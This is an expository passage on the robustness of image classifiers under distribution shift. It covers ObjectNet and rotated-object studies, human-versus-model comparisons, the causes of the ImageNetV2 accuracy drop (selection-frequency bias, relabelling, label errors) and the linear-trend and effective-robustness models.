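ObjectNet contains only objects that people keep indoors and can pick up and turn. It has no animals, and bicycles are its only vehicles, so it tests a narrow part of what ImageNet networks can do.

The controls are also incomplete. Some objects are hard to balance in an odd position, so the actual rotations are less evenly spread than the assigned ones and still depend on the class. Workers often held such objects, and Borji found many photographs in which the hand covers part of the object. Soft things such as clothes have no fixed shape to rotate. Random assignment also doesn't control colour or material, and some classes usually come in particular colours.

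Labels are also hard to match between the two datasets. ObjectNet has a class called "chair", but ImageNet's chairs come in specific kinds, such as barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs, and an ordinary kitchen chair is none of these. Some ObjectNet classes are hard even for people to tell apart. Borji listed padlocks and combination locks, envelopes and letters, and several sorts of towel. Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people could identify only by reading the packaging, but did not count them.

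Scores also depend on how the test is run. ResNet-50 got 36.2% in the zooming study, while the larger ResNet-152 got 29% in the original one. The number of permitted answers may explain this, since a network choosing among the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet has fewer wrong answers available than one choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Differences of a few points between ObjectNet scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one network is more accurate than another.

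The 95% figure for humans is not directly comparable with any of these scores. As Borji pointed out, listing everything in a scene is a different task from naming one object, and a person who lists several things has several chances to include the right one.

### Turning only the object

Computer graphics allow a cleaner test of pose, because researchers can rotate an object and leave everything else unchanged. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, shown against a plain grey background. Most were vehicles and street furniture, chosen with self-driving cars in mind. The network Inception-v3 was 83% accurate on ordinary views of these objects, slightly better than on ImageNet, so the artificial look of the images was not a serious obstacle.

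When the objects were then placed in random poses, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. The network could give a fire engine or school bus lying on its side almost any label. Across all poses, it used 990 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference.

The 3% figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also changed the object's position and distance. Correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. A separate test changed one thing at a time, starting from random poses that the network had classified correctly. Typically, a turn of only 8 to 10 degrees caused a mistake. But many of these starting poses were already unusual, and the network may have been close to failing on them. Small turns cause fewer mistakes when the object starts in its normal position. In a later experiment, five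 newer networks still got 91% to 100% right when the objects were turned 10 degrees from upright.

Different networks fail on the same poses. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet and ResNet-50 got more than 99% wrong. Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. After Alcorn and colleagues added random poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those 3D models looked like from all sides, but little about classes such as buses or traffic lights in general.

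Larger training sets helped more in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022), which used the same graphics method to make 27,540 images of 17 objects and tested 38 networks on them. Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average when an object was turned more than 10 degrees from upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained with 300 million extra images, had the smallest drop. Training method and network size also mattered, since another network with 3.6 billion training images did slightly worse. Abbas and Deny chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which probably makes the drops somewhat larger than they would be for objects picked at random.

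All the networks did worst when the object was rotated by 90 degrees. EfficientNet-L2 mistook a tank in one such position for a shield, and a cannon for a harp. Weaker networks did better when the background behind a rotated object stayed upright, presumably because they recognised the scene, whereas the strongest did better when the background was rotated with the object. This suggests that a mismatch between object and scene confused the strongest networks.

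Abbas and Deny also tested combinations of changes. For most networks, accuracy on combined changes was roughly the product of the accuracies on each change alone. For example, a network that gets 80% of rotated objects right and 90% of shrunken ones should get about 72% (0.8 × 0.9) of objects that are both rotated and shrunken. In the tests, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points when objects were turned in all three directions and made smaller. This may help explain why ObjectNet, whose photographs combine unusual rotations, viewpoints, rooms and framing, is so hard for networks trained on ImageNet.

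The same study found a smaller drop with real objects. It tested the networks on about 10,000 frames, covering ten classes, from a collection of videos that workers had filmed while walking round everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost no accuracy. The comparison is rough because ImageNetV2 has so few photographs per class. The objects in the videos may also have been in fairly normal positions, since walking round an object does not show it upside down.

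### People and networks on unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 volunteers and 12 models on the same 147 computer-generated images of 51 objects. Each chose between two names for the object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some volunteers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and others for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. All later saw the images again with no time limit.

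| Who was tested | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people were not affected by rotation at all. With 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image networks. Ollikka and colleagues concluded that recognising an object in an odd pose takes extra mental steps, which the networks lack because they process every image in a fixed number of steps. (Other researchers have measured how long people need for ObjectNet photographs themselves.)

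The researchers chose the images in a way that favours people. EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, and the wrong answer offered was the one it had given. This is the same kind of selection as in ImageNet-A, though much milder. Without it, the gap is smaller but remains. On the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had classified correctly, the five image networks averaged 80% and people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%.

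The networks also tended to fail on the same images, while people who saw the images only briefly failed on others. All five networks labelled a folded stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, but most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds chose correctly. Jellyfish were harder for people, who seemed to notice the overall shape and mistake the animal for a lampshade.

Gemini's score shows that a model can match people on this test. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, so they could use the two names while processing the image, as people with unlimited time could. This may explain Gemini's score, but so may differences in training data, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

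### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of viewpoint mostly test models on more than naming an object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether vision models can mark out the same object in pictures taken from different angles. Accuracy typically declined as the new angle got further from those the model had been given.

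*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could judge how far an action had progressed, using example pictures taken from the same camera position or a different one. Most models did substantially worse when the position changed. GPT-5 was affected less. One measure of its error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, while a second score stayed at 89.4. *OneScene-Bench* (October 2026) reported that both open and commercial models still had trouble matching objects across several views of one scene and noticing when the views contradicted each other. These tasks require relating several images, so poor results on them don't show that a model would fail to recognise a chair lying on its side.

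Scores on ObjectNet have risen greatly. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learned from billions of captioned images and classify an image by matching it to written class names.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
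| MoE-ViE, largest version | 85.1% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 93.2% |
| Small standard model (ViT-B/32) | 67.5% | 59.3% | 50.6% | 27.8% |

The three large models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores cover 1,000 classes, including all the dog breeds, and ObjectNet has far fewer, so the higher scores don't mean that its photographs are easier for these models. But the models have overcome most of the difficulty that limited ResNet-152 to 29%. The small model in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues trained on captioned web images as a baseline, still does much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

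## How image selection, labels and human ability bear on the drop

ObjectNet's creators deliberately photographed objects in unusual positions, so it is no surprise that networks did worse on it. The drop of about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2 is more puzzling, because Recht and colleagues copied the original process as closely as they could. Later researchers traced much of this drop to a statistical flaw in how Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones, and some of it to photographs with several correct labels. Others tested whether people also do worse on the new images.

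### Matching images on a noisy measurement

Recht and colleagues chose new images that Mechanical Turk workers selected about as often as the original validation images of the same class. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this procedure can make the new set harder than the old one because only about ten workers judged each image. That gives a rough estimate of the image's true selection frequency, which is the share of all such workers who would select it.

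Their example uses two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will do so. The kept coins have the same record as the coins in pile A, but they are still fair, so they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

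The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with photographs. Suppose 60% of all workers would select a certain photograph. In a sample of ten workers, seven or eight will select it about a third of the time, which makes it look better than it is. Other photographs will look worse than they are, but these errors don't cancel out, because a raw Flickr search probably returns more poor examples of a class than good ones. Among Flickr photographs with eight votes out of ten, more are therefore overrated than underrated. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a vote when its creators built the dataset, so the same score is less likely to be too high by chance.

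Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model. The true selection frequencies of the Flickr photographs follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Those of the ImageNet photographs follow Beta(α + 1, β), which has more weight at high values. If n workers vote on each image and researchers then match the two pools on those votes, the true frequencies in the matched set follow this mixture:

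n/(n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Beta(α, β)

The first term is the ImageNet distribution that the researchers wanted to reproduce, and the second is the raw Flickr distribution. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the second term has a weight of 4/14, so about 29% of the matched set still follows the raw Flickr distribution. This share falls to 9% with 40 workers and approaches zero as the number of workers grows without limit. In the ten-worker example, the average true frequency is 0.60 for ImageNet, 0.50 for Flickr and 0.57 for the matched set.

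Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single image. If seven of ten workers select a photograph, its expected true selection frequency in this model is 0.67 if it came from ImageNet and 0.64 if it came from Flickr. Researchers need new votes to detect this difference, because they chose the images so that the original votes would match between the two sources.

### New votes and a smaller drop

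Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set, with 40 workers judging each image. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. Recht and colleagues had earlier measured a slightly higher rate for the ImageNetV2 images (73%) than for the original images (71%).

Both later figures are much higher than the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and accepted only those with a 95% approval rate on previous tasks. They also stopped workers from judging the same image twice, which had happened in the earlier project. These changes should have affected both sets about equally, because each grid mixed old and new images and workers did not know which was which.

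They also found signs of the bias in the original votes. They repeated the matching with five votes per image and measured the result with the remaining votes. The matched images averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching, the same as ImageNet, but only 0.69 on the others. When they varied the number of votes used for matching, the accuracy drop fell from about 14 points with five votes per image to 12 with ten, and it showed no sign of levelling off.

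To estimate how much of the drop the bias explains, Engstrom and colleagues calculated what classifiers would score if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. If s is the true selection frequency, a(s) is a classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with that frequency, and p(s) describes how common such images are in the original set, then:

adjusted accuracy = ∫ a(s) p(s) ds

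This gives more weight to the kinds of images that are scarcer in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet. But researchers can't observe s directly, and using the measured frequencies instead brings back a weaker version of the same bias. The remaining drop therefore depends on the number of votes and on how researchers correct for noise in those votes.

| Adjustment for selection frequency | Average drop left (points) |
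|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| 5 votes per image | 8.5 |
| 10 votes per image | 7.3 |
| 40 votes per image | 5.7 |
| 40 votes, jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The jackknife is a standard way to reduce bias from a limited sample. The researchers left out one vote per image at a time, measured how much the estimate changed, and used the changes to project the estimate for unlimited votes. The method assumes that the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes per image. The bias departed slightly from this pattern, which suggests that the estimate of 4.6 points is still too high.

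For the last row, they fitted a smooth distribution to the true frequencies, allowing for the randomness of the votes. They also fitted a smooth curve to accuracy at each frequency. These fits attribute 8.1 of the 11.7 points to selection frequency. The result depends on the types of curve they chose, but it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible.

The adjustment also lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

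The remaining 3.6 points may include more bias of this kind. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the model does not account for this. Standards may also have changed between the two projects. The original images satisfied the workers who built ImageNet, and the 2018 workers then judged them again, while the new images only had to satisfy the 2018 workers. Engstrom and colleagues could not correct for any such change without knowing more about both projects.

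### An artefact or a weakness

One conclusion is that most of the drop is an artefact of the replication. If Recht and colleagues had measured selection frequency perfectly, they would probably have found a drop of about four points, equivalent to much less than five years of lost progress. That leaves a much smaller drop to be explained by adaptive overfitting from test set reuse and any other distribution shift.

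But the correction doesn't make any classifier more accurate on the ImageNetV2 photographs. ResNet-152 still gets a third of them wrong, although their labels passed a check by hand and workers selected them about four times out of five. The networks lost about eight points of accuracy on images that people selected slightly less often. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with Recht and colleagues that classifiers are sensitive to selection frequency, and described this as a distribution shift that deserves study.

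Whether this sensitivity is a weakness depends on why workers leave some images unselected. The object may look unusual or be hard to see, in which case a more capable network should still recognise it. But the label may also be wrong or name a minor object in a crowded scene, and a network can then lose points for a reasonable answer.

### Relabelling the original images

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the whole ImageNet validation set. They had noticed that many photographs show several equally prominent objects but have only one label. Some labels were wrong because the original workers had judged one class name at a time. A worker might accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa without knowing that "feather boa" was also a class. A few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically identical.

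The researchers used the predictions of six networks to suggest labels for each image. For about half of the images, all the networks agreed with the original label, so they kept it. For the other 24,889, five people judged whether each suggested label was correct, and the researchers combined their answers according to how reliable each person seemed. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They discarded the other 3,163 images because no label had enough support.

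Beyer and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of an image's new labels. They called the score ReaL accuracy, short for "reassessed labels". It is a version of multi-label accuracy, which credits a network for naming any object present in the image. A combination of the three best networks scored 89.0% on the original labels and 91.2% on the new ones.

However, recent progress looked smaller when measured with the new labels. A one-point gain on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

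Beyer and colleagues found that the best networks had partly learned ImageNet's labelling patterns. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Naming one of the valid objects at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but a network called Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and even the older VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also found, in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), that ImageNet's data collection introduced biases that leading models exploit.

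Learning labelling habits is a different kind of overfitting from tuning on a test set. A network can learn these habits from the training images alone, without anyone looking at its test score. They would also raise its score on a hidden test set labelled by the same process, so even the "super hold-out" that Recht and colleagues recommended would not reveal them.

### Counting wrong labels and excusable mistakes

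In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues used a statistical method to find suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then had Mechanical Turk workers check them. They reported an error rate of over 5.8% for the ImageNet validation set, according to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Russakovsky and colleagues had found five errors in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. The difference may partly reflect how strictly each group defined an error. Animals are a particular problem, and an earlier study estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images have the wrong label.

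Wrong labels can affect comparisons between networks. Northcutt and colleagues found that the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels if originally mislabelled images became only 6% more prevalent in the test set.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop on ImageNetV2, because they lower scores on both test sets. If wrong labels alone had caused ResNet-152's drop, about one in seven of the otherwise correct labels in the new set would have to be wrong. Recht and colleagues reviewed the new images by hand, so they are unlikely to have missed that many errors.

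In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, a panel of experts reviewed all the remaining mistakes of two leading models. Peychev and colleagues report that 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) were doubtful. In these cases the model was right, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was flawed. Vasudevan and colleagues also revised the labels to merge classes that overlap or contain one another.

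The experts sorted the other 378 mistakes, made by a model called ViT-3B, into four groups:

| Type of mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Confusing two very similar classes | 242 |
| Naming a close relative of an object that has no ImageNet class | 54 |
| Naming something that often appears with the object but is absent here | 52 |
| Failing on an unusual example of the class | 30 |

Most of these mistakes therefore involve similar classes, such as two dog breeds. Such reviews take experts a long time, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to do something similar and ran it on the mistakes of 962 models. The program first removes supposed mistakes that match another valid label for the image. For example, it accepts "tusker", ImageNet's class for animals with tusks, for a photograph labelled "African elephant". It then sorts the remaining errors by type and treats any that fit none of the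 types as serious failures.

Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors. Of the errors that remained under multi-label accuracy, confusions between similar classes made up as much as 88% for plants and animals and 50% for manufactured objects. As models improved, serious failures declined faster than errors overall. By 2023, the best models had a multi-label accuracy above 95%.

These figures may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the program always assigns the mildest explanation that fits. Of the 378 mistakes that the experts had sorted, it classified 16% as serious failures, and its category matched the experts' for 73% of the rest.

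Later work has continued to find problems in the dataset. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) discusses duplicate images and photographs with several valid labels.

### Multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2

None of these studies shows whether labels explain the drop on ImageNetV2, since that depends on whether its images have more valid labels than the original ones. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that ImageNetV2 images do have more. It uses new labels from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). In that project, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images received more than one label (23.85% received two and 24.03% received more than two), compared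 with only about 16% of images in the original validation set, as relabelled by Beyer and colleagues.

Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 ImageNet models on the original ImageNet validation set and on ImageNetV2. The models' top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. Their ReaL accuracy was 0 to 11 points lower, and for 78 models the drop was less than one point.

The researchers also compared each image's valid labels with the same number of top predictions from the model, so an image with three valid labels was scored on the top three predictions. They averaged the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then averaged those groups with equal weight. This reduced the drop to between 0 and 6 points. They concluded that the reported drop came largely from judging images with several objects by a single label.

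That conclusion depends on comparing labels from two projects. The original images average about 1.2 accepted labels, while the ImageNetV2 images average at least 1.9. If the people who relabelled ImageNetV2 were more willing to accept extra labels, more answers would count as correct on the new images, and the drop would shrink even if models recognised them no better. Among images with the same number of labels, models still tended to score lower on ImageNetV2 under the stricter measure, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the drop.

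*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison by using the same judges for both sets. Three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images and marked each one as correct or incorrect. About half of the images came from the original validation set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2.

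In this first review, 18.2% of the original images had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy. Shankar and colleagues considered top-5 accuracy too generous because a model can cover all five of ImageNet's turtle classes with its five guesses. The ranking of models changed little between measures.

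The two sets look much more alike when the same judges assess both. Anzaku and colleagues report that, in samples of 1,000 images from each set, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels. The difference is about 4 points, compared with 32 points in their own data, so most of the larger difference probably comes from the labelling methods.

Shankar and colleagues still found that multi-label accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points for every model they tested. Extra labels may therefore explain part of the original drop of about 12 points, but they leave a substantial part unexplained. The exact share is uncertain because it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 the final 1,000 images came from. If some came from the easier versions, that would also have reduced the drop.

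The effects of labels and selection frequency probably overlap too. Workers may skip a photograph because its labelled object is a small part of a crowded scene, and a model may name a different object for the same reason. Subtracting both effects from the original 12-point drop would then count some images twice.

### How people do on the new CIFAR-10 images

If the new images are harder to recognise, people should lose accuracy on them too. Recht and colleagues tested this on a small scale with CIFAR-10. They took roughly the hardest 5% of images from each test set, judged by how many classifiers got them wrong, which gave them 500 original images and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students labelled all of them in random order, without knowing which set each image came from.

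The students averaged about 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones, so the new images were no harder for them. Four students did better on the original images and five on the new ones. Both sets were hard for people as well, since no student scored above 85% on either.

With only 115 new images, each student's score on them has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. It also did not cover the other 95% of the images. A new test set could have more images of moderate difficulty even if its most difficult ones were no harder. Recht and colleagues described the result as preliminary.

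### Trained people on both ImageNet sets

Shankar and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on ImageNet, in which five of the researchers labelled images. ImageNet is difficult for people mainly because they have to know its 1,000 classes, so the five first practised on validation images excluded from the test. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog competition judge with 20 years of experience. During the test they could search the class list and look at 100 training images per class.

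They then labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, mixed in random order. This took a median of 36 hours per person, spread over about a month. Labellers A, B and C had seen the images during the earlier review, so they waited six months before starting their training. Labellers D and E had never seen them.

The table shows multi-label accuracy for three models and the five people. The last two columns cover only the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

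| Model or person | All classes, original | All classes, V2 | Objects, original | Objects, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixResNeXt | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
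| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Over all classes, none of the five people's accuracy differed by more than one point between the original images and ImageNetV2, while the models in the table lost between 5 and 8.5 points. FixResNeXt lost about six points, even though it had trained on a billion Instagram images. Its accuracy was close to the best person's on the original images, but all five people beat it on ImageNetV2, where the best person led it by almost 11 points on object classes.

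With 1,000 images in each set, the difference in one person's accuracy between the two sets has a margin of error of almost two percentage points. People may therefore be slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2, but their drop is clearly smaller than the models' drop.

People and models also tended to fail on different images. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images were in both groups, and both contained dogs.

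The researchers who took the human test also decided which labels were correct, so they could have favoured their own answers. To limit this, they could not look back at their answers before the final review, and they mixed in model predictions so that reviewers would not know which answers came from people. D and E, who had not taken part in the first review, did as well as most of the others. Any remaining favouritism should also have raised human scores on both test sets, so it would not easily explain why people showed so little drop.

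The people had advantages that the models lacked, including unlimited time and a written guide, so the experiment is a poor measure of how ordinary people would do on ImageNet. But it shows that the objects in the ImageNetV2 photographs are recognisable and that accuracy above 96% is possible on both sets.

Ordinary workers selected the ImageNetV2 images less often than the originals, which suggests that the new images are a little less obvious. Trained people still identified them almost as accurately as the originals, while the models' accuracy fell. This weakens the view that the drop is only an artefact.

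### Time as a measure of difficulty

Labelling time is another indication of difficulty. Shankar and colleagues identified 756 original images and 714 new ones that people typically labelled within a minute. The difference is only about two standard errors, but it fits the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured for the new images.

Even on these quickly labelled images, the models did worse on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 fell from 86.8% to 79.6% and FixResNeXt from 96.2% to 92.3%, while all five people scored above 97% on both sets. The drops were somewhat smaller than on the full sample, so the images that took longer to label account for some of the drop, but not all of it.

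A minute is a very long time for recognising an object, however, and people probably spent much of it finding the right class name. David Mayo and colleagues measured recognition more directly in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). They flashed each image for a controlled length of time and then asked people what it showed. An image's minimum viewing time is how long people must see it to recognise the object reliably, and it ranges from a brief flash for easy images to several seconds for hard ones.

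This measure avoids a problem with selection frequency, which can be low either because an object is hard to see or because people disagree about the class name. Mayo and colleagues applied it to images from ImageNet and ObjectNet and found that both datasets contain relatively few hard images. Nearly 90% of the models' performance came from images that people find easy. As the required viewing time increased, the models' accuracy fell steeply, while people with enough time remained accurate. Models trained on both images and text lost the least accuracy.

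## The linear trend across models and the measure of effective robustness

People lost almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2, while every model lost an amount that could largely be predicted from its original accuracy. Later studies found that the linear trend Recht and colleagues had reported between original and new accuracy also appears on many other test sets. Theory gave no reason to expect this, because standard results only limit how far a classifier's accuracies on two distributions can differ, and the models could have been scattered anywhere within a wide band.

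The slope of the linear trend across models is a large part of the evidence that overfitting from years of tuning did not cause the accuracy drop. Researchers also use the trend as a baseline for judging whether a new training method makes a classifier more robust or only more accurate.

### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher.

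Suppose the difficulties in a test set also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To find the classifier's accuracy, imagine adding a random number Z from the standard normal distribution to each image's difficulty, and counting the image as correct if τ + Z is below s. Each image then has the same chance of being correct as before, Φ(s − τ). The sum τ + Z follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so:

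accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, reverses Φ. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Let z₁ and z₂ be a classifier's transformed accuracies on the original and new test sets:

z₁ = (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for s and substituting the result into the second gives:

z₂ = u·z₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

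The skill s no longer appears, and u and v depend only on the test sets, so all classifiers lie on one straight line when both axes use the probit scale.

For example, suppose σ is 1 in both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2, or about −0.35. PNASNet's original accuracy of 82.9% becomes 0.95 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.35 gives 0.60, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72.5%.

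| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy in this example | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |

One small increase in difficulty therefore nearly reproduces all three drops and also produces a slope above 1 on ordinary axes. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 30.0 points in the example, a slope of about 1.14. The bell curve is highest in the middle, so the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by more points for a classifier near 50% than for one near 80%. With these numbers, the slope is above 1 wherever original accuracy is above about 57%.

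A harder test set can produce a slope above 1 even if later classifiers are no less fragile than earlier ones, which slightly weakens the slope as evidence against adaptive overfitting.

On probit axes, the measured slopes are below 1. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for 50 networks on ImageNetV2. This line predicts accuracies of 72.2%, 66.7% and 43.9% for the three classifiers in the table, almost exactly their measured values. For CIFAR-10.1, the slope is 0.842 on probit axes, compared with 1.69 on ordinary ones. In the difficulty model, a slope below 1 means the new images vary more in difficulty than the original ones. If σ were 1 in the original sets, it would be about 1.11 in ImageNetV2 and 1.35 in CIFAR-10.1. Mild overfitting could also lower the slope, and the line alone can't distinguish between these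 two explanations.

Recht and colleagues stressed that their model was an illustration, not the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which is roughly true of the networks they tested. It would not describe people well, since people tend to fail on different images.

### Why similar classifiers form a line

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explained the linear trend starting from the earlier finding that classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. Their explanation doesn't assume any normal distributions.

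Suppose three classifiers are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and each one gets right every image that a weaker one does. The second classifier then also gets right a group of images that the first gets wrong, which is 10% of the test set, and the third gets right another 10% that the second gets wrong. If these two groups make up about the same share of a new test set, the three classifiers will still lie near a line. But if the first group grew to 40% and the second disappeared, the classifiers could score 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line.

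The explanation therefore requires that stronger classifiers correctly classify nearly every image that weaker ones do, and that the shift does not change the sizes of these groups too much. Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers. For every pair, the weaker classifier was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and for 76% of pairs, on fewer than 5%. If two classifiers with 60% and 70% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this would happen on 18% of images.

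To check the second condition, they compared how often each combination of right and wrong answers from every group of three classifiers occurred on the two test sets. They left out images that all three got right or all three got wrong, because these move all three classifiers' points up or down together. Each combination was between 0.69 and 1.38 times as common on ImageNetV2 as on the original images, give or take less than one percentage point.

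Three classifiers with original accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must all lie within 4.2 points of a single line if the shift is this size and, for each pair, only the weaker classifier is right on at most 5% of images. If their mistakes were independent, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which would put the 70% classifier 16 points below the line through the other two.

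The real classifiers fit a line better than this argument guarantees. On probit axes, all of them were within about one point of the fitted line. But two straight segments on ordinary axes fit almost as well, so the probit fit is only weak evidence for the bell curves in the difficulty model. The argument guarantees little for CIFAR-10, because some rare combinations became much more common on the new images, but those classifiers also lie near a line.

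Mania and Sra could not say whether classifiers are so similar because of the training images, the network designs or something else. Their analysis suggests two ways a classifier could rise above the line. It could misclassify different images than earlier classifiers do, or it could learn from other data and do especially well on the kinds of images that are more common in the new test set.

### Effective and relative robustness

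More accurate classifiers usually do better on new test sets too, so a higher score there doesn't show that a training method has made a classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues gave an example of two models, one that scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

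To separate robustness from accuracy, they compared each model with the linear trend. Let β(x) be the new accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with original accuracy x. Then:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(original accuracy)

The trend line is a fit to 78 standard ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness. The axes use logit scaling, which has nearly the same effect as probit scaling. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

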